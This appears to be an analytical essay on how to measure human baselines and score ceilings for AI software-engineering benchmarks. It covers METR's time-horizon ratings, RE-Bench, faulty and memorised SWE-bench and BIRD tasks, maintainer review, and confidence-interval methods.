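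This incentive can be strong. Suppose each success earns a $200 bonus, and a contractor who has spent an hour on a hard task expects to need five more hours, with a 25% chance of success. Continuing would earn an expected $10 an hour in bonuses, while a new one-hour task with an 80% chance of success would earn an expected $160 an hour. Even if the contractor were certain to solve the hard task, finishing it would earn only $40 an hour, so an engineer capable of solving it would still earn more by switching.

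Designers can remove most of this incentive by making the bonus proportional to the expected length of the task, or by giving people no other task until the time is up. A flat payment also removes the reason to switch, but it gives people less reason to try hard. Under any scheme, designers should ask everyone who stops early to write down why. Stopping because of an unfamiliar library should affect the estimate differently from stopping for a meeting, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart later from a recording.

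### Rating tasks by successful attempts only

METR set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. It ignored failures partly because estimating, for every task, how the chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts than it could collect. It also wanted to exclude failures with little relevance to models, such as those of people who got bored.

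Averaging only the successful times tends to underestimate how long a task takes, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. Suppose four engineers would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, and the slowest gives up at the eight-hour limit. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 4 hours, but the geometric mean for all four would have been about 5.7 hours.

Guessing makes the bias worse. Suppose a task requires finding a hidden setting, and each guess takes an hour and has a 20% chance of being right. If everyone quits after one wrong guess, all the successful attempts take one hour. METR would rate this as a one-hour task, although someone who kept guessing would need five hours on average.

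When a task's time rating is too short, a model that solves it gets too little credit, so METR expected the bias to make its estimates of models' time horizons too low. It worried most about longer tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. If the bias grows with task length, METR's figures would also understate how fast models are improving, because only the newer models solve long tasks.

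A later reanalysis supports the first concern more than the second. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and found that models' time horizons rose by 28–47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The correction therefore seems to lengthen most horizons by roughly the same proportion. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the others and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

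A human score is the share of attempts that succeed, so failures can't be ignored. METR's task lengths measure how long a task takes someone who can do it. Estimating how many engineers can do it requires going back to the failed attempts and deciding which ones count.

### A human time horizon of 90 minutes

METR also calculated a time horizon for its contractors, as it does for models, by finding the task length at which they succeeded half the time. This was about 1.5 hours. METR had expected about eight hours, because it paid people for up to eight hours and a person given that long should be able to finish about half of all eight-hour tasks.

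METR considers the lower human figure artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. It warns against comparing that figure with the time horizon of about 110 minutes that the same paper gives OpenAI's model o3. Taken at face value, the comparison would mean that AI had overtaken the contractors by early 2025.

METR's own data allow a rough test of that explanation. It found that people's times on a task roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the typical (median) engineer needs m hours and the spread between people is a factor of s, the share who finish within a limit of L hours is

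$$P(\text{finish within } L)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(L/m)}{\ln s}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. ErnestScribbler's results imply a spread of about 2.3, so roughly two-thirds of people would take between 1/2.3 and 2.3 times the typical time. For a 90-minute task and an eight-hour limit, the formula gives 98%. Only half of METR's contractors succeeded on tasks of that length, so slowness can explain very few of their failures.

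The expected figure of eight hours is too high, though, because METR's ratings leave out anyone who doesn't finish. If the typical engineer would need eight hours to solve a task, half the people finish within the limit, and the geometric mean of their times is only about 4.1 hours. METR would therefore rate it as a four-hour task with a 50% success rate. Even if nobody had lacked expertise or given up, the contractors' time horizon would have been around four hours.

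The gap between four hours and 1.5 hours could have more than one cause. If half of the failed attempts at 90-minute tasks would have succeeded had the person stayed, the success rate would have been 75% and the human time horizon would be well above 1.5 hours. If only a tenth would have succeeded, the rate would have been 55% and the horizon would barely change. METR doesn't report how many failures had each cause.

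Failures from lack of expertise are also harder to dismiss than failures from boredom. The human upper bound concerns a single engineer working across the whole benchmark, and that engineer will lack expertise on some tasks too. A contractor's failure with a tool they have never used is therefore relevant to the bound, even though it isn't evidence of what a specialist could do. METR is probably right that 1.5 hours is too low, but its evidence doesn't show by how much.

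*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless argues for comparing models with people's actual success rate at each task length. METR instead requires a model to succeed on 50% of tasks at every length, even where people succeed less often. If people solve 35% of six-hour tasks and a model solves 40%, the model falls short of METR's standard at that length even though it did better than the people. Using human success rates, the essay projected that models would reach human level in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty.

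The proposal is sound if the 35% reflects what engineers can do. If half the people who failed had simply moved on to better-paid tasks, METR's payment scheme would make the model look better in the comparison. A designer who wants to compare success rates therefore needs participants with a good reason to keep working.

### Eight hours on RE-Bench

RE-Bench avoids some of these problems by giving people a fixed eight hours and measuring how much they achieve. One task is to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model as much as possible, without changing what the program does. Another is to repair a model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. Every improvement earns a better score, so people have a reason to use all eight hours.

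Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, reported 71 attempts by 61 experts. They compared the experts with the best AI agents of the time at three total time budgets:

| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | the experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

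Those agents are long out of date, but the reversal still matters to anyone choosing a time limit. With the same tasks and experts, a two-hour test would have shown AI far ahead and an eight-hour test people slightly ahead. The 32-hour result for people is the best of four eight-hour attempts, not what one person would achieve in four working days. Part of the experts' lead at 32 hours therefore comes from choosing the best result.

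For its time-horizon calculations, METR set the RE-Bench pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A good share of people fall below a mark set this way. For example, if four people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, the average is 0.5 and three of the four fail. A model that reaches the pass mark has matched an average expert given a working day, which is a lower standard than the human upper bound.

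Recording scores throughout an attempt is more informative than recording only the last one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people with AI help on a similar task, speeding up a fine-tuning program. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the scores people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A designer could use the same method to find how many hours an unaided engineer needs to match a model, though METR's own scores aren't a human baseline because the participants had AI help.

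A score taken two hours into an eight-hour attempt can be misleading, because people who know they have all day may spend the first two hours reading the code and setting up tests. With a two-hour deadline, they would work differently and probably finish more of the task in that time. If the two-hour score matters, some people should attempt the task with a two-hour limit.

### Anthropic's hiring test

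Anthropic's experience with a hiring test shows that a time limit can determine whether people or a model do better. Since early 2024, applicants for its performance engineering jobs have had to speed up a program for a simulated computer chip. More than 1,000 candidates have completed the test, according to Hume, who designed it.

Hume's test originally had a four-hour limit. The Decoder reports that more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was outscoring nearly every candidate within that limit, so Hume changed the test and cut the time to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human candidates within the new limit.

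The score is the number of clock cycles the finished program needs, so lower is better. The table combines results from Anthropic's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge* and from the notes Anthropic published with the test's code. A "harness" here is software that lets a model spend more computation on a problem.

| Who, and under what conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
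| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 |
| Best person, two hours | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in a harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in a harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | 1,363 |
| Best person ever | substantially below 1,363 |

When the model and the people each had two hours, the model's program took 12% fewer cycles than the best person's. With no time limit, the best person beat every result that Anthropic listed for its models. That person's program took at least 24% fewer cycles than the best two-hour human solution, and probably far fewer. An upper bound on human performance estimated from the two-hour results would therefore have been much too low.

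Increasing the model's time from two hours to 11.5 reduced its cycle count by about 6%, and improving the harness reduced it by a further 8%. A fair comparison therefore has to include both how much time a model had and how it used that time.

The candidates wanted a job, which gave them a better reason to persist than METR's contractors had. Many kept working past the four-hour limit because they enjoyed the problem. Their results are probably closer than the contractors' to what skilled engineers can do when they try hard.

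The test still has limits as a human baseline. It is a single task, and the top human result is the best of more than 1,000. Anthropic hasn't said what that result was or how long it took, so outsiders can't check the size of the human lead. Anthropic also chose not to ban AI tools, so some human results may include help from a model. Stronger Claude models have appeared since then, so the lead may no longer exist.

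### Tasks too long to time

By late 2026 the best models could finish work that takes a person days, and few benchmark designers can afford to have people attempt such tasks. METR's paper values an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer. Suppose a designer wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts fail after using the full time. The designer would pay for six attempts, or 240 hours, at a cost of about $34,000. Twenty such tasks would cost nearly $700,000.

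METR therefore relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. METR (2026) expanded its original set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31.

For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while testing that the task worked. It also considers the lengths of similar tasks that people have completed. Testers may already know how the task works, which would make them faster than a newcomer. Experts can badly misjudge how long outsiders need, as METR found when it timed contractors on SWE-bench tasks labelled "under 15 minutes".

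These weaknesses mattered more as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set had few very long tasks, their human times were more often guesses, and the model could already do nearly all of them. Since May, METR has warned that measurements with that set of tasks are unreliable above 16 hours.

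In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from tests that include much longer tasks. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

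How much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel out. If experts guess too high on some tasks and too low on others, the average over many tasks will still be about right. ErnestScribbler found that including this kind of uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by only 14%. Shared errors matter far more. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

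Designers can check for an error shared across their time estimates by choosing a few long tasks at random, paying people to complete them, and comparing the measured times with the estimates. If people consistently take twice as long as estimated, the other estimates are probably too low as well.

An estimated time, like the difficulty labels on SWE-bench Verified, can't give a human score because it doesn't show how many engineers would finish the task. METR's contractors often failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than 40 hours. For tasks this long, a designer who needs a human score can follow RE-Bench by paying people to work for a fixed number of hours that fits the budget, then comparing what people and models have achieved by the end.

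## Faulty tasks and the highest score anyone can reach

More time or pay won't help an engineer pass a broken task. The task's text may omit a requirement, the tests may reject valid solutions, the reference solution may be wrong, or the software that runs the tests may fail. A designer who doesn't find these faults will count them as the engineer's failures in the human score.

### How a good solution can fail

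In one SWE-bench task, a user of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it. An engineer could reasonably fix this by making the setting work. But OpenAI explains that the tests require an exactly worded warning that the setting is deprecated (due for removal). The issue text doesn't mention a warning, and the solver can't see the discussion of the original fix, where the project's developers settled on the wording.

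Other tests insist on a detail that makes no difference to anyone using the program. A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type information to appear in its diagrams. The original developer put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
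```

The issue text doesn't mention this function. An engineer who chose another name could produce correct diagrams and still fail, because the import would crash before any test ran. OpenAI found that many valid solutions failed this way.

A wrong reference solution can make the correct answer fail. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator called `isnotoneof`, which should return true when a value is not in a list. The developers first wrote it to do the opposite and later fixed it, but a task in SWE-Bench Pro uses the tests from before the fix. The number 3 is not in the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, yet the test passes only if the operator returns `false`. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this case from an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks.

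Running the reference solution against the tests catches some errors of this kind. The audit in *CodeAssay* (2026) found seven tasks whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. Running the solution won't catch a mistake that it shares with the tests, so someone has to read both.

The environment can also decide the result. One SWE-Bench Pro task includes a test from Teleport, a system for controlling access to servers. The test needs SoftHSM, a program that imitates a secure device for storing keys. SoftHSM is missing from the task's environment, so the computer skips the test, and the scoring program counts this as a failure. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, dropped the task because no change to the code could pass it. Environments also vary between machines. The results page *SWE-bench Verified* covers only the 484 of the 500 tasks that Epoch AI,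 which publishes the page, validated on its own infrastructure.

Some faults instead raise the scores of both people and models. In another flipt task, the tests check only how a new cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

### Calculating the ceiling

The expected human score combines the engineer's results on sound tasks with their results on faulty ones:

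$$U = v\,s + (1-v)\,g$$

Here v is the share of tasks that are sound, s is the engineer's success rate on those, and g is the chance of passing a faulty task. Suppose v is 0.92, s is 0.95 and g is 0.20:

$$U = 0.92 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.20 = 0.874 + 0.016 = 0.89$$

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the engineer solves 437 of the 460 sound tasks and passes 8 of the 40 faulty ones. Their score is 445 out of 500, or 89%, although they solve 95% of the sound tasks.

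Setting s to 1 gives the benchmark ceiling, v + (1 − v)g. In this example it is 93.6%, so a perfect engineer would still fail 32 tasks.

g depends on the kinds of faults. An engineer has almost no chance of guessing the exact wording of a warning, but nearly everyone passes a task whose tests check very little. If 32 of the 40 faulty tasks are impossible and anyone can pass the other 8, g is 0.20. If an auditor counts only impossible tasks as faulty, g is close to zero. Also counting tasks with weak tests lowers v and raises g, so designers need to use the same definition of "faulty" for both.

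### What memorised answers do to the score

Suppose a model matches this engineer on sound tasks, but saw the reference solutions in training and passes 90% of the faulty ones. Its score is 0.874 + 0.08 × 0.90, or 94.6%. It passes 28 more tasks than the engineer, all of them faulty, and also outscores the perfect honest engineer, who gets 93.6%.

OpenAI describes an example of this in a Django task. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and reasoned that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

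A maintainer who remembers the original fix also has a higher g. Memory can raise a model's score on sound tasks as well, so removing the faulty tasks from a comparison removes only part of the advantage from memory.

### How developers filtered SWE-bench

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024, its engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. The 93 developers who passed then graded the 1,699 tasks, with three developers grading each one. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three gave its issue text or its tests a grade of 2 or 3 (the worst).

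According to OpenAI, the developers found unclear issue texts in 38.3% of the tasks and tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major faults. Since the first two shares add up to 99.4% but only 68.3% of the tasks were rejected, at least 31% must have had both problems. From the roughly 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

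Removing a task whenever any one developer objects also removes some sound tasks. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of the sound tasks, three developers would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

The best result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from easier tasks, because the share that developers expected to take over an hour fell from 22% to 9%. But scores also rose among tasks with the same time estimate, as you would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks of every length. A human score on one version therefore can't be used for the other, because v and the difficulty of the sound tasks both changed.

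### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions the text doesn't mention | 18.8% |
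| Other faults | 5.1% |
| No material fault found | 40.6% |

A task from sympy, a mathematics library, belongs in the second row. The original developer fixed three separate problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task text describes only one. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The faults affect 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. If the other 418 tasks are sound, v is 0.836. With g at 0.20, the ceiling is 86.9%, and an engineer who solves 95% of the sound tasks would score about 83%. The best model score at the time was 80.9%, so the gap between that model and the engineer may have been about two points, rather than the nearly 20 points implied by assuming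 that people would score close to 100%.

The other 418 tasks may include some with weak tests, which an audit of failures would miss. Tasks that o3 solved every time are unlikely to be impossible, unless it had memorised the answers.

The audit can also be used to estimate how many faulty tasks the 2024 screening missed. About 32% of the screened tasks survived, and if 16.4% of those were faulty, the screening missed faults in about 5% of the original sample. The developers rejected the other 68.3%. Even if every task they rejected was faulty, they missed about one faulty task in 14, and they missed a larger share if some of the rejected tasks were sound.

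OpenAI's other reason for stopping was memorisation. To find out what three models remembered, it had GPT-5 question them about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, supplied the new text pattern from the fix and the numbers of the changed lines.

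GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks. If all of them were among the 82 faulty ones, its g was about 38%. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, so it stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

Seeing test results, like knowing the answers, can help a solver pass more faulty tasks, because the results can reveal a missing name or message. GPT-5.6 reached 89.7% on SWE-bench Verified when Tao and colleagues gave it feedback from the benchmark's own tests, above the 86.9% estimated here. A human score from people who saw test results therefore also needs a higher g.

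### SWE-Bench Pro before and after repair

OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than five months. When it audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI reports that the best model score had already reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks on either count. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones on the agents' count, or 42% on the engineers'.

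Weak tests explain part of this. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and a model can pass such tasks with an incomplete solution. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set, counting only unsolvable tasks, and got 15–24%. If so, the highest score anyone could reach without lucky guesses would be between 76% and 85%.

To repair the benchmark, Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the agents' reports. A person would need about as long to attempt every task in SWE-bench Verified once. The researchers repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89.

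| Main problem | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests need something the text doesn't state | 119 | 22 | correct solutions fail |
| Text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | correct solutions fail |
| Text gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | task is too easy |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | incomplete solutions pass |
| Scoring program or environment | 228 | 19 | correct solutions fail |
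| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were necessarily faulty. In 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Some of those tasks may never have received a wrong score.

The engineers' rule for missing requirements was that the text must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but must not explain how the reference solution achieves it. In one task, a program had to list installed Mac applications, and the tests expected the name `Sample` where the text led solvers to report `Sample.app`. No model configuration passed until an engineer added to the text that the program should remove the `.app` ending. All five systems tested afterwards passed.

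After each change to a task's text, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution attempted the new version. The researchers kept the change only if this engineer passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that a task is well specified, because a person has solved it from the text alone, but the results don't provide a human score, because the researchers kept only the versions that the engineer solved.

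Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark (99.4%), and at least one other leading model solved each of the remaining four. The highest possible score is therefore at or near 100%, and an engineer's failures on this version would mostly reflect skill, time or working conditions. Memorization may have raised the models' scores, because the original fixes were public before the models were trained.

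Reading the tasks had not revealed all the faults, and Dan and colleagues found 39 suspect tasks only by examining solutions that the tests had rejected. Similarly, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 15 errors in another agent benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, that would have been hard to find before models came close to the top score. Skilled baseliners can expose such faults earlier if the designer reads their failed solutions and asks them what went wrong.

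### Errors in BIRD and Spider

Benchmarks of database queries have even higher error rates. In an audit published in January 2026, Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the questions in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set (263 of 498), and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public reference queries (76 of 121).

They built an AI agent that tested each reference query by running further queries on the database. Two researchers checked every error it reported and upheld 228 of the 274 on BIRD. The remaining 35 errors came from an earlier audit and from looking for similar mistakes in other questions.

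One BIRD question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. In a Spider question about the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf, the reference query swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches northern Ukraine. About 30% of the faulty BIRD questions were ambiguous, so a careful solver could choose a sensible reading and still fail.

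To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from the development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. Most of its newly accepted answers were already right, or became right once the question was clear. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference queries. On average, the corrections turned 16 failures into passes and 8 passes into failures.

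The audit covered BIRD's development questions, whereas the human score of 92.96% comes from the hidden test set. That score seems hard to reconcile with the error rates the audit found, but Jin and colleagues could not check the test set, so nobody knows whether its error rate is similar.

If it is, v is 0.472, and annotators who answered every sound question correctly would have had to match the reference on 87% of the faulty ones to score 92.96%. That could happen, because the people tested were BIRD's own annotators. The team that produced the final answers was their own, with the same hints and often the same misunderstandings. In the schools question, grades 1 to 12 means K-12 according to the hint, so anyone who followed it would give the wrong answer and be marked correct.

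The test set may also be cleaner. If the annotators passed only half of its faulty questions, at most 14% could be faulty. They wrote queries for the test set last, after months of correction by experts. Models also scored higher on it. GPT-4 got 54.89% on the test set and 46.35% on the development set, according to the BIRD project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Correcting errors in the development set in 2023 raised GPT-4's score there to 49.15%, closing about a third of the gap. The rest could simply mean that the test databases are easier.

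Either way, an outside engineer who knew that K-12 includes kindergarten could write a better query than the annotators and lose the point. The same doubt applies to models such as Google's Gemini-SQL2, which led the benchmark in mid-2026 with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Its 13-point shortfall may come from bad queries or from good ones that differ from a faulty reference. To find out, independent engineers and the model would have to answer the same corrected questions. That test is now easier to run because BIRD's team released a corrected development set in November 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited.

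### When maintainers judge the code

Even sound tests check only part of what maintainers consider when they review a change. Maintainers also look at whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch and asked them to ignore missing tests.

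The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them pass the automated tests. To adjust for noise in the reviews, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure. If maintainers would merge solutions to 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores under review were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores under the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

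Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good patches at random, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to about 41% good patches instead of 50%. Some of the rejected human patches may also have fallen short of current standards, so the 32% may not all be noise. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

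The 68% is not a human baseline either, because the original developers had usually revised their patches after reviewers' comments, while the models submitted once with no feedback. An engineer's first version would probably score below 68%. METR also notes these unequal conditions and doesn't claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

Human review can also be more lenient than the tests. For example, a maintainer may accept a function with an unexpected name that the tests would reject. METR looked for such cases in 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task. METR's sample was small and not random, and a weak model's patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair, so this result may not contradict OpenAI's finding that most of the often-failed tasks it audited were faulty.

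The human upper bound therefore depends on whether tests or maintainers do the scoring. The original patches score 100% under the tests, because the benchmark's designers kept only tasks whose reference solution passes, but 68% under maintainer review. An engineer whose patches were equally good would get about the same scores. To compare people with models under review, a designer would have to collect one submission per task from each and have the same maintainers judge them all, mixed together.

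## Calculating the estimate and its uncertainty

The designer calculates the human score by averaging the results of the attempts on each task and then averaging across tasks. The score depends partly on chance, because other engineers or a different sample of tasks would have given a different figure. Designers can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true score in about 95% of repeated studies.

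### An interval for the share of tasks solved

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula known as the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the Exec-CSN study, students eventually solved 52 of 64 tasks, or 81.25%. The formula gives

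$$\frac{0.8125+0.0300\pm 1.96\times 0.0511}{1.0600}=\frac{0.8425\pm 0.1002}{1.0600}$$

which runs from 70% to 89%. These are the true success rates that fit reasonably well with 52 successes. At a true rate of 70%, students would solve about 45 of the 64 tasks on average, and 52 would be near the edge of what luck could produce.

The interval accounts only for random variation. The students saw the test results between submissions, and no formula based only on 52 and 64 can correct for that.

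Many researchers use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which works badly for small samples and for scores near 100%. If engineers solved 33 tasks out of 33, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the true score were certain to be 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 90% to 100%. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. The Wilson interval did well even on small samples, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible score as equally likely. For the Exec-CSN result, the Bayesian method also gives about 70% to 89%.

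The 97% that writers quote for BigCodeBench came from a subset of unstated size, and sample size matters a great deal for a figure like this. The two invented counts below both round to 97%.

| Tasks solved | Wilson interval | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 33 | 85% to 99% | 91% to 103% |
| 291 of 300 | 94% to 98% | 95% to 99% |

A model with a true score of 90% could match the engineers in the first case but would almost certainly score below them in the second.

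### When attempts come in groups

The Wilson formula treats attempts as independent, but a strong engineer tends to pass many tasks and a weak one to fail many. Suppose four engineers each attempted 16 of the 64 tasks and solved 16, 15, 12 and 9. The total is still 52, but the engineers' scores range from 56% to 100%. Their average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 9.9 points, twice the 4.9 points calculated from 64 independent attempts. Four engineers are also too few to give a good estimate of how much engineers vary, so the standard error is usually multiplied by 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval would then run from about 50% to 100%.

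This split is invented. Xie and colleagues don't say how many students took part, so readers can't make the correction for the real study.

The general rule comes from survey research. If each group supplies m attempts, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent. If ρ is 1, everyone passes all their tasks or fails them all, and each person counts as a single attempt.

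Related tasks have the same effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it in AI models' results. In a set of school maths problems generated from templates, ρ was 0.74, so variants of the same template added little information. When 100 problems were drawn from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals included the true score just 51% of the time. Results were much less correlated within software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was typically between 0.03 and 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Nobody has published such figures for engineers, whose results may vary more between projects than models' results do.

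*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without a correction for grouped questions on three tests of language models. The corrected error was 1.1 times the uncorrected error on one test and three times on another, so a designer can't predict the size of the correction without looking at the data.

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, makes the correction without a formula for ρ. To resample by person, a computer randomly draws four times from the four engineers, allowing repeats, and includes all of an engineer's attempts each time that engineer is drawn. It then calculates the score. It repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing single attempts instead would split up each engineer's attempts and make the interval too narrow.

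When METR calculates models' time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Its HCAST tasks fall into 46 families, one of which is crossword puzzles of different sizes. For a human score, the designer must resample engineers as well as families. The designer can draw the two separately and multiply the counts, so an attempt by an engineer drawn twice, on a family drawn three times, counts six times.

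METR also gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of four tasks therefore counts twice as much as a family of one, instead of four times. This keeps large families from dominating the score. It also changes the quantity being estimated, so the human score and the model's score must use the same weights.

Resampling can't make up for having too few groups. For the four invented engineers, it gives an interval of 66% to 97%, which is much too narrow. Qiu found that intervals from resampling templates contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten, while intervals from resampling two software projects contained it only 53% of the time. A study with 20 or more engineers is much safer than one with five, even if both groups do the same total number of tasks.

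Whether a designer needs to resample families also depends on the claim. If the designer draws tasks at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and makes claims only about those 500, the random draw already allows for differences between projects. To make a claim about software projects in general, the designer must treat the benchmark's twelve projects as a small sample.

### Samples with too many easy tasks

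A wider interval doesn't correct for a sample that is easier than the benchmark. For example, suppose 60% of a benchmark's tasks are easy, but the organisers give people 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, so that 80% of the sample is easy.

| Tasks | Share of benchmark | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

People solved 44 of 50 tasks, or 88%. Weighting each success rate by its group's share of the benchmark gives a lower figure:

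$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.60=0.81$$

The extra easy tasks had inflated the score by seven points. The standard error of the weighted score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{40}+\frac{0.4^2\times 0.60\times 0.40}{10}}\approx 0.065$$

so the interval is about plus or minus 13 points. The ten hard tasks cause 90% of the variance. With 25 tasks of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 9 points either way, without any more work if hard tasks took no longer than easy ones.

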